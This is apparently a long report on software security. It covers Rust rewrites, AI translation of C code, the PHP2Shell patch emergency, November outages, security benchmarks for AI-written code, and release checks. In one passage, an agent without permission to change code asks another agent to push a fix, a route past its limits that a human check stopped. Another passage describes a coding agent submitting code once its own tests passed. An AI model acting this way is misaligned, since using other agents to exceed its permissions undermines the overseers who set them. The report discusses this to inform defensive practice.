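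A more serious limit is that Rust's memory rules do not prevent flaws of logic. The hospital website that doesn't check which patient is asking would be just as vulnerable in Rust, since reading another patient's appointments breaks no rule about memory. Wallach makes a similar point about *parsers*, the parts of a program that turn incoming data, such as a PDF or a web address, into a form the program can use. A parser written in a safe language can still misread its input, and other code may then make a security decision based on the mistake.

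If memory errors cause less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, replacing all its remaining C and C++ would remove at most a fifth of those now being reported. It might remove a larger share of the danger, since Vander Stoep regards memory errors as unusually powerful and says attackers can combine them to get past other defences. The gain would be much larger for most software in C and C++, which is closer to where Android was in 2019.

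### Paying for the replacement

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Almost no open-source project could afford this. It helps that some code is much riskier than the rest. Parsers take in data from untrusted sources, and Wallach says hand-written parsers in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80% of vulnerabilities.

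Google followed this reasoning with the modem in its Pixel 10 phone. The modem handles mobile connections and runs tens of megabytes of code, most of it memory-unsafe. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (April 2026) describes how engineers replaced only the parser for the Domain Name System, which translates names such as web addresses into network addresses. They adapted an existing open-source Rust library instead of writing their own, and the new code came to 371 kilobytes in total.

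The library depends on more than 30 others, which someone now has to keep up to date. The phone also ran slower and used more power in some tests, because general-purpose Rust routines had accidentally replaced faster ones made for the modem. Google fixed this with one line of script. Older C functions still store the parser's results, so memory-unsafe steps remain just outside the new code.

### Can AI translate the old code?

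AI could make much larger replacements affordable. In written testimony for the June hearing, Cable said security rewrites that used to take years and cost millions of dollars can now take weeks and cost thousands. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports his claim about cost for a first draft, but much less for a finished replacement.

Conventional tools have been able to translate C into Rust for some time, but the code they produce is long-winded, unsafe throughout, and has the same memory errors as the original. AI models can write Rust more like a person would, but they usually failed in the first tests on whole projects. In *Translating C to Rust*, Larson (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 15% of 100 C projects at the first attempt and 37% when it could repair its mistakes.

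Feeding errors back to the model has helped in other tests too. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) used this method with the older GPT-4o to raise the success rate for translating 2,653 C programs from 54% to 80%. Some kinds of vulnerability in the C code remained in the Rust translations. Researchers have since worked on larger projects, where one function's translation can break another's. *ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) puts a wrapper around each translated function so that the rest of the program can call it as before. An agent then handles the parts that require looking at the whole program.

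In June 2025, DARPA began funding six teams to automate the job through Wallach's programme, TRACTOR. Its reason, given on its *TRACTOR* page, is close to Cable's: "it's not enough to rely on bug-finding tools". Intel is taking part with its IDEAS tool, which forbids unsafe code in the main translation. Ordinary software decides what to translate next, and the AI model only fills in each piece. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, tested the tool on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, chosen to include difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translations passed all their tests at the first attempt, and 75 did when the model could see test results as it worked. o1 attempted different projects, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

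Intel's larger experiment shows that safe code does not necessarily work. Intel used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 112,000 lines of a program based on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, and deliberately left out the existing tests. The model translated around 4,600 pieces for about $2,500, an average of 55 cents each. At $1,000 a line, the same job would cost $112 million. The translated program compiled and contained no unsafe code, but some of its commands crashed immediately.

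A developer then spent eight hours and another $6.50 on AI help to repair it. One faulty comparison checked whether two items were in the same place in memory instead of whether their contents matched. The compiler had accepted this because it was memory-safe, and it would also have accepted a similar mistake in code that checks permissions. After the repairs, a standard benchmark ran without crashing and one command gave exactly the right output on a large project. This is impressive for a day's work, but it isn't enough evidence to justify replacing a library that millions of people use.

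*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that when its tool, Rustine, produced a translation that failed some tests, developers needed 4.5 hours on average to finish it.

Projects in everyday use have also begun to switch to Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The team checked the result with *differential fuzzing*, which feeds the same odd inputs to both versions and compares what they do. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one, but that the translation needed continuing human oversight.

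Andreas Kling used two coding agents to port parts of the Ladybird browser to Rust. He decided himself what to port and chose parts with extensive tests, according to Willison (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, moved to Rust from Zig, another language that leaves memory largely to the programmer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's creator as saying that a large percentage of the bugs on his list would be compiler errors in safe Rust. Programmers have long advised against rewriting a large program from scratch, but coding agents "change that equation", according to Willison's post about Bun's move.

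As with bug-finding, the slow part is now the work after the AI finishes. The think tank IFP, which proposes securing 100 million lines of critical code, says human review has become the main bottleneck in translation. Wallach thinks showing that two versions are equivalent is harder than translating, because old programs often have poor tests and no specification besides the code itself.

AI can write some of the missing tests. In Intel's trial on 68 libraries, Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests that covered an average of 88% of the branches in the code, for about $13 a library. These tests guided the translator as well as expert-written tests did. But they check that the Rust code behaves like the original C. If the C code doesn't verify who is making a request, a faithful Rust translation won't either, and it will still pass the tests.

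### Software with a proof

Tests also cover only the cases someone tries. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR project, which combines AI with conventional program analysis and aims to guarantee that translations are correct. Some smaller programs already have guarantees this strong. The best-known is seL4, an operating-system *kernel*, the core that controls what every other program can reach. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as mathematically specified. The proof rules out buffer overflows in that code, even though C itself does not prevent them.

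A later proof shows that if the system's permissions are set up correctly, a program running on seL4 can't change data it has no permission to change, a security property called integrity. This holds for every input and every program, including one an attacker controls. The proofs apply to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors, and assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level instructions are correct. They don't cover flaws inside the programs that run on the kernel, so a hospital website on seL4 could still show one patient another's appointments.

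The original proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools, so such proofs have mostly been for small, critical components. Developers can reuse verified parts in older systems. *Bridging the Gap* (Ciarrocchi, 2026) describes Eurydice, a tool that turns verified Rust into C for places where Rust won't run.

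## The PHP emergency and the November outages: how fast to patch

Memory-safe languages and proofs help with code that someone writes or rewrites. Software already in use still depends on patches, and in October 2026 much of the web needed one on the same day. By some estimates, more than 70% of all websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two memory errors in the program that runs PHP code. Under the right conditions, either error could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The pair became known as PHP2Shell.

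### Known since 2024, urgent since August

PHP's developers had come across one of the two flaws before. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024, the first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw. PHP's security team suspected that someone might be able to exploit it, but couldn't find a way.

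The team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to take servers down, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. The foundation says they tried to act but couldn't choose a fix, and calls this "a structural failure".

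AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. For this flaw, the audits mainly showed that a known problem was dangerous. Being unable to see how anyone would exploit a flaw was once a fair reason to put off a difficult repair, but it is a much weaker reason when a model can search for a way with little effort. Mozilla's habit of fixing Firefox bugs without first asking whether anyone could exploit them looks sensible by comparison.

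Three teams found the same cause within two weeks, so PHP couldn't assume that only friendly researchers would find it. But two of the three were connected through OpenAI's programme, so an outsider was probably less likely to find it than the three discoveries suggest.

### The leak

PHP planned to announce the flaws on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report and within the usual 90-day limit. It had already sent the fix to distributors, the organisations that package software for others, so that all users could update at the same time.

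At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a since-removed post on the forum Hacker News that cited a "reliable source". The security firm watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward by a day, but couldn't publish it immediately because it was still packaging the fix.

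Two mistakes made the wait more dangerous. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix, hours ahead of everyone else. The foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

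On the evening of the leak, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had no technical details to share. In *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), it told organisations to prepare to patch and, if they couldn't patch quickly, to consider cutting internet-facing applications off from public networks. The next day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

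Many operators weren't ready to install the fix when it arrived. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it was in place.

Others had no official fix to install. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but the project now supports only version 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files and sites, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

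### Why a fix starts a race

During the patch gap, attackers can study the fix while many systems still lack it. An attacker who develops an exploit can try it on every unpatched server, whereas each operator has to install the fix separately. An embargo, the agreed period of silence before an announcement, is meant to let all operators start patching at the same time. Chainguard's early release let its own customers patch sooner, but it also let attackers start studying the fix sooner.

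AI speeds up attackers. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, cite a November report in which Google said attackers were using AI agents to study security patches. They also quote Justin Cappos of New York University, who thinks AI is not quite as good at writing fixes as at exploiting bugs. Operators would still have to install even a perfect AI-written fix. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that by 27 October operators had patched just over 10 million of the 42 million internet-facing PHP services that the scanning company Censys tracks, or about 24%.

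How long operators have to patch depends on what counts as exploitation. The table lists observations of PHP2Shell published by several organisations, with times counted from the official release at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The second row comes from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which describes a network of decoy servers set up to record attacks.

| What happened | Time from the official fix |
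|---|---|
| Amazon recorded an attempted attack (InfoQ) | 4 days before |
| A decoy server received a suspicious request (OffSeq) | 16 hours before |
| Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws (Greig) | 4 days after |
| CISA listed both flaws as exploited (Greig) | 5 days after |

The first two rows record attempts, which may have had no chance of working. OffSeq's decoys can't be taken over, so they can only show that somebody tried. CISA's list also doesn't show whether any attempt succeeded, because the agency counts failed attempts as "active exploitation". *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA had seen no exploitation on the day of the release.

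The attempt that Amazon recorded is the oddest of the four because it came about three days before the public leak. Someone could have found the flaw independently, one of the many people told in advance could have leaked it, or a researcher could have been testing. An average "time to exploit" that includes cases like this can be negative, and a negative average is little help in judging how long an operator has to install a fix. A better measure is the time from when a fix becomes available to the first successful attack.

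For PHP2Shell, that was probably four or five days. Two large security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) notes that the security industry was by then under scrutiny because the attacks it had warned of were slow to appear. A day later, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the researcher Marcus Hutchins calling new evidence "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks.

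The reassuring reports hold only for October, and the calm may not have lasted. On 4 November Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". In December Irei was still asking whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks in the first week is weak evidence of overreaction, because operators had by then patched millions of servers and taken others offline. The lack of attacks does suggest that an organisation able to patch within a day or two had less need to shut its site down. On 20 October, however, nobody could know that working exploits would take so long to appear.

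Patching PHP once wasn't enough, because on 23 November Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the attack route. A few days earlier, Oracle had released a fix for a critical flaw in Java, a language that many large companies depend on. Calif had also found that flaw with help from AI, and CISA urged everyone to install the fix. Companies can't keep up an emergency procedure through many months like these if it exhausts the staff each time.

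### The outages of 11 to 17 November

Patching quickly has its own risks. When several well-known services failed within a week, many people suspected that quick patching was the cause, but the public explanations support this for only one of the failures.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had recommended the PHP patches in October. On 17 November, an internal NSA network for classified communications went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements can be true, since maintenance normally includes installing patches, but the NSA hasn't publicly confirmed Clayton's account.

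Microsoft and Apple blamed their own changes for outages in November, but neither described those changes as security patches. On 11 November an outage interrupted Microsoft's email and other workplace services around the world. Microsoft traced it partly to a server upgrade and later to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI agents had not caused the outage, but didn't say what the fix was for. Apple said an internal update had disrupted Apple Music and the App Store on 17 November.

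The other explanations don't mention patching. On 13 November a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase blamed delayed payments on 16 November on a software bug. United Airlines had a system outage the same day, and Marriott reported a technical problem with sign-ins the next day. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

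One official attribution is not enough to show that emergency patching has made outages more common. Testing that would require comparing failure rates for emergency and ordinary changes, which no organisation in this group has published. But the NSA and Microsoft cases illustrate two kinds of fault that a patching procedure has to handle. In Clayton's account, systems failed as soon as they restarted, while Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months.

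### Official deadlines

US federal agencies must now patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. CISA introduced the rule on 10 June 2026 in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two earlier directives (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). One reason CISA gives for the change in its notice (2026) is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

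The deadline depends on whether the public internet can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether a successful attacker gets full or partial control. Depending on these factors, the agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or can wait until the next upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). For example, the three-day limit applies to a listed flaw on a public-facing system if attackers can automate the exploit or would gain full control. Weekends count toward the deadline. An agency that can't patch in time can disable the system or take it off the internet.

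Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the whole scheme. By the same date, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will make matching rules mandatory. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence technology, that the directive covers only civilian agencies. It therefore doesn't apply to the NSA, and the three-day limit can't explain the NSA's outage.

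Anthropic advises organisations to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours once an exploit exists. CISA gave agencies three days from when it listed the PHP flaws. It listed them on the evening of Monday 26 October, so the deadline was Thursday 29 October, eight days after the fix came out. CISA had urged everyone to patch immediately on 21 October, but that was only advice. Experts had found exploits by Sunday 25 October, so an organisation that applied Anthropic's 24-hour limit from then would have finished by Monday, about when CISA's three days began.

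Under a stricter reading, the count would start even earlier, because Calif already had an exploit in August and had shown it in a video before the fix came out. Operators rarely know when the first exploit exists, so for a critical flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, it is safer to count from the release of the fix. Here, that would have meant patching by 22 October.

Many organisations fall far short of either standard. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, cites figures from Verizon's 2026 data breach report showing that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fully fixed 38%.

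The directive also instructs agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. This is worth doing because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, and there were attempts on PHP servers before 21 October.

### An example with 10,000 servers

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 servers with the same flaw and patches them at a steady pace. One unpatched server running for one day counts as one server-day of exposure. If the work takes 14 days, the average server waits 7 days, for a total of 10,000 × 7 = 70,000 server-days. If it takes one day, the average wait is half a day and the total is 5,000 server-days.

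Those days are more dangerous once working attacks exist. If attacks start four days after the fix, which roughly fits the public evidence on PHP2Shell, the 14-day rollout still has about 7,140 unpatched servers (10,000 × 10/14) at that point, while the one-day rollout has none. These servers wait another five days on average, for a total of about 35,700 server-days under attack.

Suppose the patch is faulty and stops every server it reaches, and staff need two hours to notice. A steady one-day rollout would have disabled 833 servers by then. If nobody was watching overnight, it could disable thousands more. Trying the patch on 1% of the servers first would limit the damage to 100 servers.

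The trial takes little time. If the other 9,900 servers wait two hours and then receive the patch over the remaining 22, total exposure is about 5,360 server-days instead of 5,000, an increase of 7%. An organisation can therefore test a patch on live servers and still finish within a day.

A small trial can miss faults that affect only some servers. If a fault affects a share f of all servers and the organisation picks 100 servers at random, the chance that at least one shows the fault is 1 − (1 − f)^100. This is above 99% for a fault that affects one server in 20, about 63% for one in 100, and only 10% for one in 1,000. A one-in-1,000 fault would break about 10 servers in the whole fleet, which is usually tolerable unless those 10 do something the others can't.

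### Installing an urgent patch safely

A *staged rollout* repeats the trial on larger and larger groups, such as 1% of servers, then 10%, then all of them. Each group has to stay healthy for a set time before the next one starts. The first group should include every important type of server, because a random 1% may leave out the one old machine that handles payments. The first group also has to go through a full restart, since the NSA's systems reportedly failed during one. Backup systems should be in a different group from the systems they replace, so one bad patch can't stop both.

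In an emergency, the organisation can shorten the waiting time between groups but should keep the groups. Even a ten-minute wait would be enough to catch a patch that prevents servers from starting. Microsoft's defect took months to cause trouble, so no realistic wait would have caught it. Staff therefore also need to be able to undo a change long after they have stopped watching it.

*Automatic rollback* means software watches for signs of trouble, such as errors or failed restarts, and restores the previous version when they pass a set limit. It is faster than waking an engineer, but rolling back a security patch also restores the vulnerability, possibly while attackers are looking for it. The rollback should therefore trigger a second safeguard, such as cutting the server off from the internet or filtering the traffic that reaches it. CISA said web application firewalls, which filter traffic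 this way, might protect PHP servers for a time. The system should also alert a person and keep the server on the list of unpatched machines, or the organisation may believe patching is finished.

In many companies, a committee that meets weekly has to approve changes to live systems, and waiting for it can use up a three-day deadline. An emergency procedure avoids that wait by letting a few named people, at least one of them always on call, approve a patch within an hour when agreed conditions apply, such as a critical flaw in an internet-facing system. They also need authority to take a service offline, because a patch may not exist yet. They record their decisions, and the committee reviews them afterwards. To act quickly, they need an up-to-date list of what software runs where, which many PHP operators lacked on 21 October.

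Software makers need a similar way to decide. PHP's fix stalled for months because the security team had to agree on which drawback to accept. The team has begun changing its process so that a majority can decide, and the foundation says a fix stuck on this kind of choice would now reach its leadership much sooner.

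## AI-written code: what it must pass before release

Agents write a growing share of new code, including some flaws that will need patching later. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code added to Anthropic's code base. He also reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Checks before release have to handle this volume.

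### Code that works but isn't secure

People who ask an agent for a program usually describe what it should do, then check that it does so. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how secure the code is when nobody mentions security. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that contained each one, and had agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agent wrote a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the old flaw still succeeded.

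The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code both worked and was secure for only 25.1% of tasks. For the other five, the figure was between 16.4% and 24.7%.

This doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task comes from a place where a developer had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases. Some agents also seemed to remember the original public code and copied it, including the flaw. Several members of the team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped to write the test and was also evaluated on it, although it ranked in the middle. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts on a different set of 48 tasks, but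 its code for six of them was insecure in all five attempts.

How often agents write secure code depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In Wu and colleagues' test, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors produced code that worked and was secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold information. Checking the length of a list is part of writing code well, so a good agent often does it unasked. But who may see which record is a policy decision, and the agent can't work it out if nobody has written it down. A memory-safe language therefore helps most with the errors that agents already avoid most often.

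### Two studies by security companies

DryRun Security had three agents build a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game, without giving them any instructions about security. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 changes the agents proposed (87%) contained at least one vulnerability. All three agents left sensitive operations open to people who hadn't logged in. In the game, their code accepted scores and balances from the player's computer without checking them. Every code base included a *rate limiter*, which restricts how often someone can try something such as a password, but no agent connected it to the application.

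DryRun sells the scanner that found these flaws. The study covered only two small applications and had no human developers for comparison. But its main finding, that agents often leave out access checks, fits Wu and colleagues' results.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) reports a broader test by IOActive, a consultancy that sells security reviews. IOActive gave 27 AI systems 730 ordinary programming requests and scored the resulting code with automated detectors. Scores ranged from 54.1% for GPT-4o Mini to 83.8% for OpenAI's Codex app with an added security skill. Missing rate limits and weak login code were among the most common problems, each affecting more than 95% of the relevant samples.

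The ranking is doubtful. Flood scored security without testing whether the code worked, and Wu and colleagues point out that code that does nothing passes every security test. StarCoder2, a small open model, came out ahead of GPT-5.4. Flood's report also gives three different averages, from 58.1% to 59.8%. The study is more useful for comparing one model under different conditions.

One of those conditions was *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Changing it moved most models' scores by less than three percentage points. However, when Flood ran the same requests five times at the highest setting, 13.8% of the individual tests got full marks on some runs and zero on others. So if a developer asks for the same code again, the new version needs checking from the start.

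### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four of the models with one extra sentence asking for an implementation that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
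| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence raised the secure share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions from about 28% to 53%. It had almost no effect on tasks that depended on which data to withhold or which network addresses to refuse.

Other tests found smaller or negative effects. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, a security instruction made more of the code secure but less of it functional, so the share that was both rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. Flood found that adding "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of nine models. The two exceptions were Claude models, and most of the others were old or small. The reminder is probably worth including with current models, because it is easy to add.

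Stating the actual rule, for example that patients may see only their own results, should help more. Clinton describes a version of this at Anthropic, where the team responds to each new kind of bug an agent discovers by adding guidance to the files that coding agents read before they start. *SecureVibe* (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions more often involved planning and testing for the task's particular security need. Extra work without that focus doesn't seem to help. Wu and colleagues found that agents that took more steps were no more secure.

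### Does it help to have a second model review the code?

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that major projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL had accepted, each of which introduced a vulnerability. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, with Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tied at the top. A review by Opus 5.5 cost about 44 cents and took less than 90 seconds.

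A second model is therefore well worth paying for, but several models still miss many of the same flaws. If the eight models had missed flaws independently, fewer than one of the 265 flaws would have escaped all eight. In fact, 23 did. The models also found only about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory errors. This matters because agents often make logic errors when they write code.

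In 68% of the misses, the reviewing model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A developer who acts on such a comment may fix something harmless and leave the flaw in place. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, which also take up developers' time, as curl's maintainers found.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write. It recommends several reviewers based on different models. Clinton says Anthropic's review agents, which each look for one narrow kind of problem, don't share blind spots. Yang and colleagues found that even models from different companies miss some of the same problems, which makes Clinton's claim hard to believe.

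### Five checks before release

Suppose an agent adds a page of test results to a hospital website, but the code doesn't check which patient is requesting them. A release process designed for software that AI will probe gives the hospital several chances to catch the mistake.

*Automated code analysis* comes first because it uses few resources and applies the same rules every time. It can find passwords left in the code, dangerous functions and outdated libraries with known flaws. It would probably miss the flaw in the results page, since a missing check doesn't match any forbidden pattern. DryRun makes this criticism of pattern-based scanners, which compete with its own product, but independent research is consistent with it. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which seven AI models consistently beat such tools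 at finding security defects during code review.

*Model review* has a better chance, because a model can read the rest of the website and notice that every other page checks the patient's identity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of proposed changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% once review agents were in use. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer flaws. A more informative figure is Clinton's estimate that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

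The reviewing model reads text that an attacker may have written, so it is exposed to prompt injection and shouldn't be able to release code on its own. Companies can also measure how well the model works. Anthropic's staff try to slip malicious changes past new review agents, and people approve the agents' comments until the agents have earned trust.

*Attack testing* uses a trial copy of the whole system, with invented patients. A tester, human or AI, logs in as one patient and tries to open another's results. This is the most direct way to catch the missing check, because it tests what the page does rather than how its code looks. It can also reveal flaws that arise only when two services are built on different assumptions about each other. Anthropic is introducing continuous AI-driven attack tests on its own trial copy, because occasional tests can't keep up with frequent releases.

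Attack testing misses whatever the testers don't try and whatever differs between the test copy and the live system. Someone also has to write down the rules the system must obey, such as Clinton's example, "user A can never read user B's data". The agent that wrote the code shouldn't be the only one to choose the tests. *DualGauge* (2025) found that the coding agent OpenHands relied on tests it had written itself and submitted its code once they passed. OpenHands did worse than Codex running the same model.

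*Build provenance* is a record of which source code produced which finished program. Without it, the hospital could check one version and release another. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered a network-management product while its maker, SolarWinds, was building it, so the company's stored source code looked clean. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google introduced in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains, sets out three levels of protection for builds:

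- Level 1 requires a record of how the program was built.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, so that later changes to it are detectable.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the build instructions, so that someone who controls those instructions can't forge the record.

The record includes a hash of the finished program. Before installing the program, the hospital's release system recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the source is the version that passed review. If anything doesn't match, it blocks the installation. This can stop an agent or a person from releasing code that skipped the earlier checks. These SLSA checks don't assess the quality of the code, so a program built from reviewed source that lacks the patient check would still pass.

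Finally, *a named person accepts the remaining risk*. Some risk usually remains, such as a minor flaw whose repair would delay an urgent fix. That person records what is still wrong, why it can wait and when someone will look at it again. PHP's security team lacked a way to make such decisions. Anthropic's guidance for customers requires approval from a code owner, who judges whether the change carries out the plan and whether its risk is acceptable.

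Human approval becomes a formality if one person has to sign off on hundreds of changes a day. Anthropic therefore sorts its code by risk. People must approve every change to some code bases, while in others Claude can approve changes and people review a sample weighted toward risky ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the aim as reducing manual review without increasing failures in production. The risk is that a dangerous change looks routine and is left out of the sample.

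A human check has already stopped one unexpected release at Anthropic. After a model upgrade, an agent that could investigate incidents but not change code messaged another Claude agent that could change code and asked it to push a fix. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for which other agents it can reach.

### Amazon's rules after the March outages

Amazon tightened its rules for changing critical systems in March 2026, after several failures of its shopping site within a week. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says that incorrect delivery times at checkout on 2 March led to 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

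Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get each change reviewed by two people, record it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-lasting safeguards that would combine fixed rules with AI agents.

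Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that this reference was deleted before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said that in that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon had also disputed an earlier report that its coding agent Kiro caused a cloud outage in December, blaming misconfigured access controls instead.

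Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. The Financial Times had reported that senior engineers had to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The reported reset covers every change to the critical systems, whether or not AI helped write it, so Amazon could have introduced it without making special rules for AI users. Amazon's statement about the causes covers one week of outages, while the deleted passage was about a trend over several months. The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI-assisted changes contributed to that trend.

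Applying the rules to all changes makes sense in any case, because a faulty change to the checkout can do the same damage whoever wrote it. The 5 March outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders as the one linked to Q, and it came from a change that bypassed approval. Requiring a second reviewer wouldn't have stopped that change unless the release system also blocked changes that lacked the required approvals.

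## Anthropic's advice to defenders: which safeguards hold against a tireless attacker

Some safeguards against intruders share the weakness of Amazon's approval process because they make an attack inconvenient but don't block it. On 10 April 2026, three days after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic published advice for security teams titled *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. In it, Anthropic says safeguards that work by making an attack tedious are now much less effective, because an AI attacker can work through the tedious steps. The company recommends safeguards that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience".

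### Safeguards that wear down

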